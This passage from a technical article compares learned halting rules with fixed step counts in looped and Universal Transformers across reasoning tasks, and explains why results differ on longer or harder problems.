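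The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of learned halting, because Chen's model also has a gate that helps it preserve its state. Without the gate, Chen's model averaged 71% on questions of 6 to 12 hops, compared with 62% for the Universal Transformer with learned halting. Its results ranged from 62% to 76% over three training runs, so the worst did no better than the Universal Transformer. The step counts are only a rough guide to how far information traveled. When a point stops updating, others can still pass information along, and the Universal Transformer solved six-hop questions with about 4.3 steps.

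On Chen's other two tasks, learned halting came closer to the accuracy of the model with a fixed number of steps. On nested true/false expressions deeper than those in training, it averaged 10.2 steps and scored 91%, while the fixed-step model scored 95%. On questions about chains of family relationships, learned halting scored 57% and the fixed-step model scored 60%, both not far above chance.

### Why do the results disagree?

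| Task | Halting rule | Steps on harder problems | Accuracy on harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves and mazes | Graves's, once per image | Rose | 47–93% |
| Decimal addition | PonderNet's, for each token | Rose roughly in proportion to length | Over 99% up to 1.3–1.8 times the training length |
| Sorting and other algorithms | Early or step-by-step, for each token | Rose | Fell sharply, even between training sizes |
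| Graph reachability | Graves's, for each point | Barely rose | High at six hops, chance from eight |

The halting rule alone can't explain these differences. Graves's rule worked fairly well on curves and mazes but failed on graphs. PonderNet's loss worked on decimal addition but did badly on binary addition in Kuo and colleagues' experiments. Their PonderNet model averaged 29.4% on 20 to 60 digits, even when they counted a sum as correct if any step produced the right answer. A model trained with a fixed 20 steps scored 34.2% by the same measure.

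The order of the digits may explain much of the difference between the two addition experiments. Kuo and colleagues wrote numbers in the usual order, so the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last column. With reversed numbers, each digit depends only on the current column and the carry from the one before, so a model can handle longer numbers by repeating the same small operation. Kuo and colleagues' average also covers numbers up to three times the training length, well beyond the range where Ibrahimli and colleagues' models stayed accurate.

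The step limit also affects which methods a model can learn. Ibrahimli and colleagues allowed 40 to 55 steps in training, enough to work through the digits in order. The models trained on the 23 algorithmic tasks had at most six steps for inputs with dozens of items, so they had to process many items at once. A shortcut that works in six steps for one input size may not work for another.

Training the model to answer early can also encourage shortcuts. Chen normally trained only on the answer after the last step. When the average loss over all steps made up 10% of the training loss, accuracy on ten-hop questions fell from 84% to 50%. These networks answered 69% of the 12-hop questions correctly after a single step, although no information could have crossed 12 links by then. They had presumably learned to guess from features such as the number of links in the graph.

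Graves's averaging also rewards useful early outputs, so it may have encouraged similar guessing in the Universal Transformer. But PonderNet's loss also trains every step, and the decimal addition models still worked on longer numbers. Perhaps a digit of a sum is harder to guess from the problem's general appearance.

### Enough steps can still fail

Even a perfect stopping rule would not help if the model's state deteriorates during a long run. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studies this in two looped Transformers without learned halting. The first runs one step per input token, and the second was trained with step counts chosen independently of the input. Both were trained to follow a chain of relationships, up to 11 links long, from a starting item to a final one.

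In the first model, the state at one fixed position holds the current item, while other positions hold the relationships still to be applied. The state also carries a signal for whether a relationship is ready to use or already used. At the 14th link of a longer chain, Liang and colleagues replaced the "ready" state of the next relationship with its "used" state, and accuracy at that link fell to 9.4%. When they added back only the difference between the two signals, accuracy returned to its normal 93.8%.

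This signal therefore works beyond the training length, which helps explain how the model can solve longer chains. On even longer chains, both the signal and the stored item get worse. The second model fails because it becomes less reliable at passing intermediate results from one position to the next.

Both models rarely correct their mistakes, so small errors add up. If a model gets each link beyond the training range right 95% of the time and never recovers from an error, it will get ten extra links in a row right only about 60% of the time. Taking more steps after an error doesn't help, nor does stopping at exactly the right time.

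### When is it better to set the number of steps from outside?

Setting the number of steps works well if the user can work out the maximum a problem could need and extra steps do little harm. Graph reachability meets both conditions. A shortest path can't have more links than the graph has points, and Chen's model usually kept its answer when it ran longer than necessary. TRM also rarely lost a solution in the 512-segment runs described earlier. When both conditions hold, a learned halting rule adds a risk of stopping too soon on unfamiliar problems.

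Knowing the input's length isn't always enough to choose a good number of steps. The table gives the accuracy that Kuo and colleagues measured on inputs of 20 to 60 symbols after training on shorter ones. Each model stopped by its own rule, without access to the correct answer. The learned rule is the one they trained by reward.

| Task | Steps equal to input length | Same, but varied in training | Learned stopping |
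|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 14.3% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Nested brackets | 34.2% | 85.4% | 93.2% |
| Listing the distinct symbols | 64.5% | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| Copying | 43.8% | 54.4% | 41.3% |

Learned stopping did best on three of the four tasks, although it could take at most 30 steps while the other two rules could take up to 60, so more steps are evidently not always better. On copying, models trained with the learned rule gave consistent results across training runs but didn't work well on longer inputs. Each stopping rule also affected how its model trained, so we can't tell from these scores which rule would work best on the same trained model.

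A learned halting rule is more attractive when the number of steps a problem needs is hard to predict from the input. Two mazes of the same size can have routes of very different lengths, so a fixed limit high enough for the longest route would waste steps on mazes with shorter ones. The user still has to check the rule on harder problems with known answers, because a model that takes more steps as difficulty rises within the training range may not keep doing so beyond it.

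When harder training examples are available, a little more training may solve the problem more reliably than either kind of stopping rule. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), looped Transformers learned longer chains of facts when trained with more recurrent steps. A model that had already learned chains of up to 20 hops needed as few as 50 further updates to exceed 90% accuracy on 21-hop chains.
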